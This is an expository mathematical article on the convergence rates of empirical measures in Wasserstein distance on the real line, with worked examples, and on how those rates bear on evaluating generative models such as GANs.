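# How fast samples converge in Wasserstein-1 distance on the real line, and what this means for judging generative models

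## What does the Wasserstein-1 distance measure on the line, and what is computed from samples?

The Wasserstein-1 distance, written W1, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a heap of sand of total weight one, spread along a line, W1 is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn the first heap into the second. Statisticians have long used it to describe how closely a random sample resembles its source. Machine-learning researchers use it to train and score generative models, programs that produce artificial data such as images, sounds or simulated measurements.

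In most of these uses the distributions are unknown, so people compute the distance from finite samples. The result reflects both any true difference between the distributions and random sampling error. When each data point is a real number, mathematicians can say quite precisely how large the sampling error is.

### Distributions, samples and generators

Let P be the true distribution of some numerical quantity, such as the height of adults in a country. Its distribution function F(x) is the probability that a value drawn from P is at most x. Given n independent points sampled from P, the empirical measure P_n is the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each point. Its distribution function is a step function whose value at x is the fraction of sampled points that are at most x.

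A generator is a model that produces samples meant to follow P. Typically, a computer draws random noise from a simple distribution and a neural network turns each draw into an output. The outputs have a distribution Q, with distribution function G, and m of them form an empirical measure Q_m. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes current machine learning in similar terms, with datasets as empirical measures and generators as rules that carry one distribution into another. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) points out that for many generators nobody can evaluate the probability the model assigns to a given output, so Q can be compared with real data only through its samples.

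*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces items, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given item came from the real data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator to make them worse. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) later replaced the discriminator with a critic, a network whose scores are not probabilities. The difference between the critic's average scores on real and generated items serves as an estimate of W1, as explained below using the dual form of the distance.

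### The least cost of moving mass

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch at the least cost. His formulation gives every place in the pile a single destination, and this can be impossible. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, give the simplest case: all the mass sits at 0, and the target has half its mass at −1 and half at +1. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle by letting a plan split the mass at one place among several destinations. A plan in his sense is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X alone has distribution P and Y alone has distribution Q. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

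W1(P, Q) = the minimum, over all such joint distributions, of the average of |X − Y|.

The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) is finite whenever both distributions have a finite mean. It has the same units as the data, so if the data are heights in centimetres, W1 is also in centimetres.

If P has all its mass at a and Q has all its mass at b, there is only one transport plan, and W1 is the distance |a − b|. With an ideal discriminator, training the original GAN amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which has the same value for every pair of distinct point masses, however far apart they are. It therefore would not indicate which way to adjust a generator that is slightly off. Arjovsky and colleagues based much of their case for W1 on an example of this kind.

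When outcomes are either yes (1) or no (0), let p be the probability of yes under P and q the probability under Q. If p is larger, turning P into Q only requires moving p − q of the mass from 1 to 0, so W1 = |p − q|. *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances* (Bobkov and Ledoux, 2020) shows that for two outcomes a distance d apart, W1 is |p − q| times d. Misplacing one per cent of the mass by 100 units therefore adds as much to W1 as misplacing all of it by one unit, so a few far-off values can make up a large part of the distance.

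The distance is named after Leonid Vasershtein but predates his work. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Wasserstein metric*, Corrado Gini defined it for discrete data on the line in 1914, and the term "Vasershtein distance" first appeared in 1970, after Vasershtein's work on systems of automata. English-language authors settled on the spelling "Wasserstein". Vershik argues in *Kantorovich Metric* that the credit belongs to Kantorovich, who stated the general problem in a 1942 note. Bobkov and Ledoux agree and write "Kantorovich distance", but they keep the letter W, which Kantorovich had used himself. Computer scientists also call it the "earth mover's distance".

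### Three ways to compute it on the line

In the plane or in higher dimensions, finding the cheapest plan is a serious computation. On the line there is a formula. Pick any point t. Under P, the mass lying at or to the left of t is F(t); under Q it has to be G(t). Whatever the plan, then, at least |F(t) − G(t)| of the mass must cross t. The distance a grain travels is the length of line it crosses, so adding up over all t gives a cost that no plan can beat. A plan that keeps the grains in their original order achieves it, because such a plan never carries mass across the same point in both directions. Hence

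W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

which is the area between the two distribution functions.

De Angelis and Gray (2021) formalize the argument in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*. They write the average of |X − Y| as the integral of F(t) + G(t) − 2H(t), where H(t) is the probability that X and Y both lie below t. H(t) is at most the smaller of F(t) and G(t), and when it equals the smaller one, the integrand is |F(t) − G(t)|.

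The order-preserving plan leads to a second formula. It sends the lowest tenth of P's mass to the lowest tenth of Q's, the next tenth to the next, and so on at every level of fineness. Write F⁻¹(u) for the quantile function, the smallest x at which F(x) reaches u. The mass at level u then travels from F⁻¹(u) to G⁻¹(u), and

W1(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du.

This formula computes the same area as the first, but with horizontal strips instead of vertical ones. If every quantile of P lies above the corresponding quantile of Q, the absolute value has no effect, and W1 is just the mean of P minus the mean of Q. For example, the W1 distance between a distribution and a copy shifted by c is |c|.

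For two samples of the same size n, the quantile formula becomes a recipe. Sort both samples, pair smallest with smallest and so on up to largest with largest, and average the gaps:

W1(P_n, Q_n) = (1/n) × the sum of |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎| for i = 1 to n,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest real point and y₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest generated one. Bobkov and Ledoux also prove this directly. A plan between n points and n points is a square table of weights whose rows and columns each add up to 1/n. The cost is linear in the weights, so some cheapest table sits at a corner of the set of all such tables, and by a theorem of Birkhoff the corners are the one-to-one pairings. Among pairings, the sorted one is cheapest.

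Sorting is also fast. Bischoff and colleagues put its running time at the order of n log n, compared with n³ for the standard exact matching method in higher dimensions. If the two samples have different sizes, n and m, the weight of some points must be split. After sorting, according to *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), a single pass of n + m operations finds the transport plan.

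### An example by hand

Suppose four real observations arrive in the order 4, 1, 9, 2 and a generator produces 3, 6, 0, 5. Pairing them in order of arrival gives gaps of 1, 5, 9 and 3, which average 4.5. Sorting both lists first pairs 1, 2, 4, 9 with 0, 3, 5, 6 and gives gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Their average, 6/4 = 1.5, is the smallest that any pairing can give, and it is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two samples.

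The area formula needs the heights of the two staircases between successive points:

| Interval | Share of real points so far | Share of generated points so far | Gap | Gap × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 to 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 5 to 6 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
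| 6 to 9 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

The last column again adds up to 1.5, and half of this total comes from the single real observation at 9. The means of the two samples, 4 and 3.5, differ by only 0.5, because some mass has to move left and some right, and these movements partly cancel in the difference of means.

### The dual form, and why critics use it

There is another route to the same number, which involves no plan at all. Take any function u whose slope is at most one, in the sense that |u(x) − u(y)| never exceeds |x − y|. Under any plan, the average of u(X) minus the average of u(Y) can be no larger than the average of |X − Y|. Each such function therefore gives a lower bound on W1. Kantorovich's duality theorem, often called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, states that the best of these bounds is exact:

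The Wasserstein-1 distance W1(P, Q) is the largest difference between the average of a function u under P and its average under Q, over all functions u with slope between -1 and 1.

On the line, a function that attains the supremum is easy to write down. It rises with slope one wherever F lies below G, falls with slope one wherever F lies above G, and can stay flat where they agree. In the example, if it starts at height 0 at the point 0, its heights at the real points 1, 2, 4 and 9 are 1, 1, 0 and 2, which average 1. Its heights at the generated points 0, 3, 5 and 6 are 0, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.5. The difference between the averages is 1.5.

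Chewi and colleagues note that, by the dual form, two distributions are within ε of each other in W1 exactly when their averages of every function with slope at most one agree to within ε. The mean is one such average, so two distributions within 0.1 of each other in W1 have means that differ by at most 0.1.

A GAN critic is a neural network trained to try to find the best u. Arjovsky and colleagues adjust the network to widen the difference between its average on a batch of 64 real items and its average on a batch of 64 generated ones, with five such updates for every update of the generator. To limit the slope, they keep every weight between −0.01 and 0.01. This guarantees only that the slope stays below some constant K, so even an ideal critic would recover W1 only up to an unknown factor. Limiting the slope also does not guarantee that the network has found the best function, as *From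 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. On the line, an evaluator can avoid both problems by sorting the two samples, which gives the exact distance between them. The remaining error comes from using samples instead of the full distributions.

### Four distances that are easy to confuse

W1 can measure the distance between any two distributions, including empirical ones, so a phrase like "the Wasserstein distance between the model and the data" doesn't specify which two are being compared. Suppose the outcomes are yes (1) and no (0), and the true probability of yes is 0.50 while the generator's is 0.60. Of 20 real observations, 9 are yes (a share of 0.45), and of 20 generated ones, 14 are yes (a share of 0.70). Each W1 distance is then the absolute difference between two of these four probabilities and shares.

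| Distance | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| W1(P, Q) | the true distribution with the generator's | 0.10 |
| W1(P_n, P) | the real sample with its own source | 0.05 |
| W1(P_n, Q) | the real sample with an exactly known model | 0.15 |
| W1(P_n, Q_m) | the real sample with a generated sample | 0.25 |

An evaluator wants W1(P, Q), which is a fixed number. The usual reported score is W1(P_n, Q_m), which is random because it depends on the samples drawn. In this example the score is two and a half times the distance it estimates. Other samples could have given a score that was too low, such as zero if each had contained 11 yes outcomes. On average, though, the score is too high.

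W1(P_n, P) has the longest history of statistical study of the four, with bounds going back to work by Richard Dudley in 1969. It involves no generator and measures only how well n sample points represent P. Bobkov and Ledoux show that it tends to zero with probability one as n grows, provided P has a finite mean. The rate of convergence depends on P.

W1(P_n, Q) arises when Q has an explicit formula, for instance when someone fits a normal distribution to data and asks how good the fit is. It is also the limit of the reported score as m grows, which is a useful approximation when the generator takes so little compute that m can be made very large. Taking this limit removes the noise from the generator's samples but not from the real data. Even for a perfect generator, where Q = P, the limit is W1(P_n, P), which is greater than zero for any continuous distribution because the real data set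 is finite.

W1 obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route), and this ties the four together:

|W1(P_n, Q_m) − W1(P, Q)| ≤ W1(P_n, P) + W1(Q_m, Q).

In the yes/no example, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.05 + 0.10, so the bound can hold with equality. A reported score differs from the distance an evaluator wants by at most the sum of two sampling errors, which are the distances from the real sample and the generated sample to the distributions they were drawn from.

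## How fast does a sample approach the distribution it was drawn from?

For most distributions that come up in practice, the average of W1(P_n, P) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same standard rate at which the mean of n measurements approaches the true mean. The results below assume that the n points are independent draws from P and that P has a finite mean.

### One coin for every threshold

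Yes/no data are the easiest case, because W1(P_n, P) is the gap between the true probability p of yes and the share of yes outcomes in the sample. The number of yes outcomes has a binomial distribution, so the share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. For 20 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.112, and the average gap is 0.088. With 80 tosses, both are about half as large. *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives the fair coin as an example where the average error is of order 1/√n and no smaller.

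For any other distribution on the line, choose a threshold x and ask of each sampled point whether it lies at or below x. The answer is yes with probability F(x). The sample's distribution function at x, written F_n(x), is the share of yes answers, so it has mean F(x) and variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/n. The average size of a deviation is never larger than the standard deviation. Hence

mean of |F_n(x) − F(x)| ≤ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) / √n.

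W1(P_n, P) is the integral of |F_n(x) − F(x)| over all x, and the mean of an integral is the integral of the means. Bobkov and Ledoux integrate both sides and obtain

mean of W1(P_n, P) ≤ J1 / √n, where J1 = ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx.

They add that the root mean square of W1(P_n, P), which gives more weight to unusually bad samples, obeys the same bound.

The integral J1 depends only on P and has the same units as the data. Its integrand is 1/2 at the median of a continuous distribution and falls towards zero in both tails, so J1 is large when the distribution is wide or has long tails. If all the data lie in an interval of length L, the integrand is at most 1/2 inside the interval and zero outside it, so J1 is at most L/2. For 100 test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the mean error is therefore at most 100/(2√100) = 5 points, whatever the distribution of scores.

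### No distribution does better

No distribution converges faster than 1/√n unless all its mass is at one point, in which case every sample matches it exactly. This does not follow from the upper bound alone.

W1(P_n, P) typically shrinks no faster than 1/√n. By the dual form, it is at least the absolute difference between the sample mean and the true mean, and by the central limit theorem this difference is typically of size σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of P. If σ is infinite, the same argument works with the average of a function that rises with slope one and levels off on both sides in place of the mean. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) derives the lower bound this way.

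The central limit theorem describes large samples. Bobkov and Ledoux prove a version with an explicit constant that holds for every n:

mean of W1(P_n, P) ≥ (1/(2√2)) × (mean of |X − m|) / √n,

where X is a draw from P and m is its median. Their proof again treats one threshold at a time. Fix x, and give each sampled point a score of 1 − F(x) if it lies at or below x and −F(x) if it lies above. Each score is zero on average, and F_n(x) − F(x) is the sum of the n scores divided by n. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in the sum, and the proof has to show that they can't cancel too well.

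To do this, we subtract from each score the score of a second, independent draw. By the triangle inequality, this at most doubles the average size of the sum. The differences are symmetric about zero, so flipping their signs at random does not change the distribution of the sum. Averaging over the second draws then leaves the original scores with random signs, and cannot increase the average size. By Khinchine's inequality, the average size of a sum of fixed numbers with random signs is at least 1/√2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum of the scores therefore has an average size of at least 1/(2√2) times the average of the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

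The average size of a single score is 2F(x)(1 − F(x)), so that square root is on average at least 2√n F(x)(1 − F(x)). After division by n,

mean of |F_n(x) − F(x)| ≥ F(x)(1 − F(x)) / √(2n).

The last step is to integrate over x. The integral of F(1 − F) is half the average distance between two independent draws from P. This average distance is at least the average distance from the median, because the median minimizes the average distance from a fixed point to a random draw. The stated bound follows.

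### Exactly when the standard rate holds

The upper bound integrates √(F(1 − F)), while the lower bound integrates a multiple of F(1 − F). The difference is small near the median, but in the tail, where F(x) is 0.9999, √(F(1 − F)) is about 0.01 and F(1 − F) is about 0.0001. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the upper bound can be infinite while the lower bound is finite, and then the two bounds don't determine the rate.

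Bobkov and Ledoux close this gap with a sharper estimate for each coin. They show that the mean of |F_n(x) − F(x)| is at most the smaller of two quantities,

2F(x)(1 − F(x)) and √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) / √n,

and at least 1/1250 of the smaller one. The constant 1/1250 is far too small to be of use in a calculation. What matters for the theorem is that the same constant works for every distribution and every sample size.

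The first quantity is smaller where 4nF(x)(1 − F(x)) is below 1. In the right tail, this roughly means that a sample has, on average, fewer than one quarter of a point beyond x. Most samples then have no points there, and the error is mainly the tail mass they miss. In the central region, the second quantity is smaller, and the error is of the usual order, 1/√n.

As n grows, the central region widens and eventually includes each x at which F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the integral of √(F(1 − F)) over this region tends to J1. If J1 is infinite, √n times the mean error therefore grows without limit. The upper bound gives a rate of 1/√n when J1 is finite. This proves the theorem that the mean of W1(P_n, P) is at most a constant times 1/√n for all n if and only if J1 is finite.

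Bobkov and Ledoux credit del Barrio, Giné and Matrán's *Central Limit Theorems for the Wasserstein Distance* (1999) with first showing that a finite J1 is also the exact condition for F_n − F, measured by area, to have a limit law. Del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues note in *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) that J1 is finite whenever |X| raised to some power above 2 has a finite mean, and that a finite J1 implies a finite variance. Normal and exponential distributions satisfy this mild condition, as does every distribution on a bounded interval. When J1 is infinite, convergence is slower than the standard rate.

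### The constants for the uniform and the normal

J1/√n is an upper bound on the mean error, and for large samples it is about 25 per cent too high. After many tosses the share of heads is close to normally distributed, and the average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (2026) derives this leading term, together with a series of corrections, from an exact formula that goes back to Abraham de Moivre. At each threshold, then, √n times the mean error tends to √(2/π) × √(F(1 − F)). For every n it also stays below √(F(1 − F)). When the integral of this ceiling is finite, the limits at the separate thresholds add up to the limit of the whole:

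√n × mean of W1(P_n, P) → √(2/π) × J1.

For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], F(x) = x. The graph of √(x(1 − x)) is a semicircle of radius 1/2, so J1 is its area, π/8 or about 0.393, and the limit is about 0.313. For uniform data, √n(F_n − F) approaches a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* (Janson, 2007) lists the mean area between this curve and the axis as (1/4)√(π/2), or about 0.3133, which matches the limit above.

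Small samples from the uniform distribution are already close to this limit. With one point, the mean error is the integral of 2x(1 − x) from 0 to 1, or 1/3. With two points, de Moivre's formula gives a mean error of 11/48, which is 0.324 after multiplying by √2. The limiting constant is therefore too low by about 6 per cent at n = 1 and 3 per cent at n = 2.

For a sample of 100 points drawn uniformly from [0, 1], thresholds near the middle contribute most to the distance. The mean gap between F_n(x) and F(x) is 0.040 at x = 0.5, 0.024 at x = 0.1 and 0.007 at x = 0.01. Averaged over the whole interval, it is 0.031.

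For the standard normal distribution, numerical integration gives J1 ≈ 1.61, and the limit is about 1.29. With a single point, the mean error is the average distance between two independent draws, 2/√π or about 1.13. The limiting constant is too high for small samples here because it includes contributions from tail regions where a small sample rarely has any points.

The table gives the mean error as the limiting constant divided by √n, next to the upper bound J1/√n.

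| Sample size n | Uniform on [0, 1], mean error | Uniform on [0, 1], upper bound | Standard normal, mean error | Standard normal, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Halving the error takes four times as many points, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A mean error of 0.01 requires about 980 points from the uniform distribution and about 16,600 from the standard normal.

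The limiting constants for the uniform and normal distributions differ mostly because of scale. Multiplying all the data by a constant multiplies W1 by the same constant, and the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has a standard deviation of only 0.289. Measured in standard deviations, they are 1.09 for the uniform and 1.29 for the normal.

Scaling also makes the normal constant easy to apply. Suppose a population's adult heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 cm. A sample of 100 people is then on average about 0.9 cm from the population in W1, and a sample of 10,000 about 0.09 cm. A perfect generator of heights would therefore also score about 0.9 cm on average against the smaller sample, even with its own sampling noise removed.

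The general lower bound is much less precise than the limit. For the standard normal, it guarantees a mean error of at least 0.28/√n, less than a quarter of the limiting value. The simpler argument from the sample mean gives a higher lower bound. The sample mean of n standard normal draws misses the true mean by 0.80/√n on average, so a sample with exactly the right shape but off-centre by this amount would still have more than 60 per cent of the total error.

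### Why the line is favourable

On the line, the amount of mass that has to cross a threshold x depends only on how much lies on each side, so each threshold can be treated as a separate coin-tossing problem. The tosses at different thresholds are not independent, because the same n points determine all of them. If too many points fall below 0.50, too many probably fall below 0.51 as well. This dependence affects how much the total error varies from sample to sample, but not its mean, because means add whether or not the quantities are independent. The error at each threshold is of order 1/√n, and a finite J1 ensures that the total error is too.

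A random sample is usually much farther from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] than the same number of evenly spaced points. Placing a point at the centre of each of 100 equal cells gives a grid at distance 1/400, or 0.0025, from the uniform distribution, because mass spread evenly over a cell is on average a quarter of the cell's width from its centre. The random sample of 100 points, at 0.031, is only about as close as a grid of 8 points, and a random sample of 10,000 is about as close as a grid of 80.

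The gaps between neighbouring points therefore account for little of a random sample's error on the line. Most of the error arises because, by chance, too many points fall in one stretch and too few in another, so mass has to travel between them. In three or more dimensions, the empty spaces matter more. Fournier and Guillin divide a d-dimensional cube into about n small cubes and observe that a random sample is reasonably likely to leave half of them empty. This forces an error of order n^(−1/d), which is much larger than 1/√n when d is large.

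## How do tails, gaps and smoothness change the rate?

On the line, only heavy tails can make W1(P_n, P) shrink more slowly than the standard 1/√n rate. The standard rate holds exactly when J1, the integral of √(F(1 − F)), is finite. Any bounded stretch of the line adds only a finite amount to J1, whether the data there are smooth, lumpy or absent. A gap between two clusters can raise the constant in front of 1/√n, but it does not change the exponent. Gaps do change the exponent for Wasserstein distances of higher order, such as W2.

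### Sparse and plentiful data

When Bobkov and Ledoux integrate their sharper bound for a single threshold over the whole line, they get two terms:

A_n = 2 ∫ F(1 − F) dx, over all x where 4nF(1 − F) ≤ 1,

B_n = (1/√n) ∫ √(F(1 − F)) dx, over all x where 4nF(1 − F) > 1.

For every n and every P with a finite mean, the expected value of W1(P_n, P) is between (A_n + B_n)/1250 and A_n + B_n, inclusive.

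A_n is the contribution from the far tails, where a sample usually has no points, and B_n is the contribution from the rest of the line, where points are plentiful. When J1 is finite, √n × A_n tends to zero as n grows, so the far tails' contribution becomes negligible compared with 1/√n.

Slightly more than two moments make J1 finite, by Markov's inequality. If |X|^(2+δ) has a finite mean for some δ > 0, the probability that |X| > x is at most a constant times x^(−2−δ). Its square root then falls at least as fast as x^(−1−δ/2), which has a finite integral over large x. With δ = 0, the argument gives only a bound proportional to 1/x, whose integral is infinite.

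A finite variance alone does not suffice. Bobkov and Ledoux give the example

F(x) = 1 − 1/((1 + x)² log²(e + x)) for x ≥ 0.

This distribution has finite variance because the integral of 1/(x log² x) converges in the tail. But √(1 − F) behaves like 1/(x log x), whose integral grows without limit, like log log x. So √n times the mean error also grows without limit, but too slowly to notice in a simulation, because log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as n goes from a thousand to a million. Bobkov and Ledoux also show that finite variance guarantees a mean error of order (log n)/√n at worst.

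### Power-law tails

Infinite variance costs more. Suppose the probability of a value beyond x falls like x^(−β). The mean is finite if β is above 1 and the variance is finite if β is above 2, so the interesting range for W1 lies between 1 and 2. Bobkov and Ledoux take a distribution symmetric about zero, with no mass between −1 and 1, and with

4F(x)(1 − F(x)) = |x|^(−β) for |x| ≥ 1.

The condition 4nF(1 − F) ≤ 1 then means that |x| is at least n^(1/β), and the two integrals are elementary:

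A_n = n^(−(1−1/β)) / (β − 1),

B_n = 2n^(−(1−1/β)) / (2 − β) − βn^(−1/2) / (2 − β).

Both terms are of order n^(−(1−1/β)), which is slower than 1/√n when β < 2. For β = 1.5, the rate is n^(−1/3). With 1,000 points, the sparse region starts at ±100, and the bound A_n + B_n is 0.20 + 0.31 = 0.51. With 8,000 points, the bound is 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times the data, compared with four times at the standard 1/√n rate.

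| Tail exponent β | Mean error shrinks like | Factor of extra data that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−0.50) | 4 |
| 1.9 | n^(−0.47) | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.20) | 32 |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 2,048 |

At β = 2 exactly, the same integrals give (2 + ½ log n)/√n, the standard rate with a logarithm attached.

Fournier and Guillin give a short argument for the slow rate. P has mass of order 1/n beyond n^(1/β), so the chance that the sample has no point that far out is at least some positive constant that doesn't depend on n. P also has mass of order 1/n beyond twice that distance. When the sample has no point beyond n^(1/β), this mass has to move at least n^(1/β) to reach any sampled point, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least of order n^(1/β)/n = n^(−(1−1/β)).

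The samples in Fournier and Guillin's argument turn up with a fixed probability, so the large average error does not come from a few freak samples while ordinary samples do much better. Dedecker and Merlevède (2018), in *Behavior of the empirical Wasserstein distance in R^d under moment conditions*, cite an exact criterion by del Barrio, Giné and Matrán. For β between 1 and 2, the error multiplied by n^(1−1/β) stays bounded in probability if and only if x^β times the probability of |X| > x is bounded. "Bounded in probability" means that, for any probability below 1, some fixed bound holds with at least that probability at every n.

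No single rate holds for every distribution with a finite mean. Bobkov and Ledoux show that for any sequence tending to zero, however slowly, some distribution with a finite mean has a mean W1 error above that sequence for all large n. Their proof uses only A_n. The function 4F(1 − F) can be any continuous decreasing function on the positive half-line that starts from 1 and has a finite integral, so one can choose it to make the error from the missing tail shrink as slowly as one likes. For example, if the probability of a value beyond x falls like 1/(x log² x), the mean error is of order 1/log n, a rate that also follows from bounds by Dedecker and Merlevède. Halving this error requires squaring the sample size, for instance from a thousand to a million.

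Every real measurement has an upper limit, so J1 is always finite in practice, but if that limit is far away, the error can shrink slowly until n is very large. If a power law with β = 1.5 holds up to a cutoff of a million, the sparse region, which begins near n^(1/β), reaches the cutoff only when n is about a billion. Until then, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3). The bound A_n + B_n is useful here because it applies at each fixed n, while the finiteness of J1 only determines the rate as n goes to infinity.

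### What a bound on moments guarantees

To compute A_n and B_n one needs the distribution function, which an analyst rarely has. Fournier and Guillin need only a moment. For data on the line and q above 1 but different from 2, their bound is

mean of W1(P_n, P) ≤ C × M^(1/q) × (n^(−1/2) + n^(−(1−1/q))),

where M is the mean of |X|^q and C depends only on q. If q is above 2, the first term is the larger one and the standard rate follows. If q is below 2, the second term sets the rate.

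For a power law with tail exponent β, the q-th moment is finite only when q < β, so this bound can get arbitrarily close to the true exponent of the rate but never reach it. Dedecker and Merlevède reach it by assuming only that x^β · P(|X| > x) stays bounded, which holds for the power law. Their rate is n^(−(1−1/β)) for β between 1 and 2, and (log n)/√n at β = 2.

Some of these results extend to high-dimensional data that are close to one-dimensional in a looser sense. In *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*, Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026) replace the dimension of the space with the covering dimension of the set on which the data lie. A set has covering dimension α if about δ^(−α) balls of radius δ cover it. For example, a curve of finite length has α = 1, even in a thousand-dimensional space. When the set is bounded and α is below 2, the W1 error has the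 standard rate.

### Gaps between clusters

F is constant in a gap between two clusters. A gap of length g with a share q of the mass to its left adds g√(q(1 − q)) to J1. Suppose that half the mass is spread evenly over [0, 1] and half over [10, 11]. The gap of length 9 contributes 4.5 to J1, and the two clusters together contribute 0.79. With 10,000 points, the mean error is about 0.042, compared with 0.0031 for the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Most of this error arises because the share of points in the left cluster differs from one half by 0.004 on average, and that much mass has to cross the gap. With 40,000 points, the error is half as large, as usual.

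Wasserstein distances of higher order behave differently. For p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein-p distance W_p(P, Q) is the p-th root of the smallest average of |X − Y|^p over all transport plans. On the line, the plan that keeps the mass in order is still optimal. But for p > 1, moving one unit of mass a long way adds more to the average than moving several units shorter distances with the same total.

The simplest example of a gap is a distribution with two equal atoms, one at 0 and one at 1. If the share of sampled points at 1 differs from one half by ε, then a mass of ε has to move a distance of 1. The mass times the p-th power of the distance is ε for every p, so W1 = ε and W_p = ε^(1/p). For n = 10,000, ε is about 0.004 on average, which makes W1 about 0.004 and W2 about √0.004, or 0.06. Since ε shrinks like n^(−1/2), W_p shrinks like n^(−1/(2p)). For W2 that rate is n^(−1/4), so halving W2 takes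 sixteen times as much data.

By contrast, the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has no gap, and Bobkov and Ledoux calculate that the mean of its W2 error squared is exactly 1/(6n). The table gives the mean of W1 and the root mean square of W2.

| Distribution | W1, n = 10,000 | W1, n = 1,000,000 | W2, n = 10,000 | W2, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.0031 | 0.00031 | 0.0041 | 0.00041 |
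| Equal atoms at 0 and 1 | 0.0040 | 0.00040 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

Samples from the two distributions are about equally far from their sources in W1. In W2, the sample from the atoms is fifteen times as far from its source as the other sample is at n = 10,000, and about fifty times as far at n = 1,000,000.

Any gap of length g has the same effect, even without atoms. If the share of points to its left is off by ε, a mass of ε must cross the gap, which adds at least ε × g^p to the p-th power of W_p. Hence W_p is at least g × ε^(1/p). Fournier and Guillin note that this holds however smooth the density is inside each cluster. For data on a bounded interval, n^(−1/(2p)) is also the slowest possible rate. On an interval of length L, |x − y|^p is at most L^(p−1) × |x − y|, so the p-th power of W_p is at most L^(p−1) × W1, and W1 has the standard rate of n^(−1/2). Bounded data with a gap therefore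 have a mean W_p error of order exactly n^(−1/(2p)). As p increases, the exponent tends to zero. In the limiting distance W∞, which measures the greatest distance any mass moves in the transport plan, the sample from two atoms does not converge.

Clustering can speed up convergence in higher dimensions, where the W1 error of a spread-out distribution shrinks only like n^(−1/d). *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) considers data inside m small balls of radius Δ, in a space of diameter at most 1. The mean W1 error is at most 12√(m/n) as long as n is at most m/(4Δ²), because at these sample sizes the clusters behave like single points. With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this holds up to 25,000 points. For much larger samples, the shape of each cluster matters and the slow rate returns. A rate fitted to small samples may therefore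 be too optimistic for large ones.

### Why low density matters only for p above 1

A gap is an extreme case of low density. If P has distribution function F and density f, the sample's distribution function at a point x is off by about √(F(1 − F)/n). Since the slope of F is f, the quantile there is off by about √(F(1 − F)/n)/f. The mass near x has to travel about this far, which is a long way where f is small.

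But there is also little mass to move. A short stretch dx holds a mass of f dx, so its cost in W1 is f dx times the distance, and f cancels. In W_p the distance counts to the power p, and a factor of 1/f^(p−1) is left over. Adding up over the line gives n^(−p/2) times

J_p = ∫ [F(x)(1 − F(x))]^(p/2) / f(x)^(p−1) dx.

For p = 1 this is J1. Bobkov and Ledoux prove the heuristic rigorously. They show that the mean of the p-th power of W_p(P_n, P) is at most (5p/√n)^p × J_p, and that for p above 1 the mean W_p error has the standard rate if and only if J_p is finite. A gap makes J_p infinite for these p, because f is zero there while F(1 − F) is not.

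Low density in the tails can also slow convergence. For the normal distribution, J_p is finite only when p is below 2, so convergence in W2 is slightly slower than the standard rate, by a factor that grows like √(log log n). The normal distribution has finite moments of every order, which is more than enough for the standard rate in W1 but does not guarantee it in W2.

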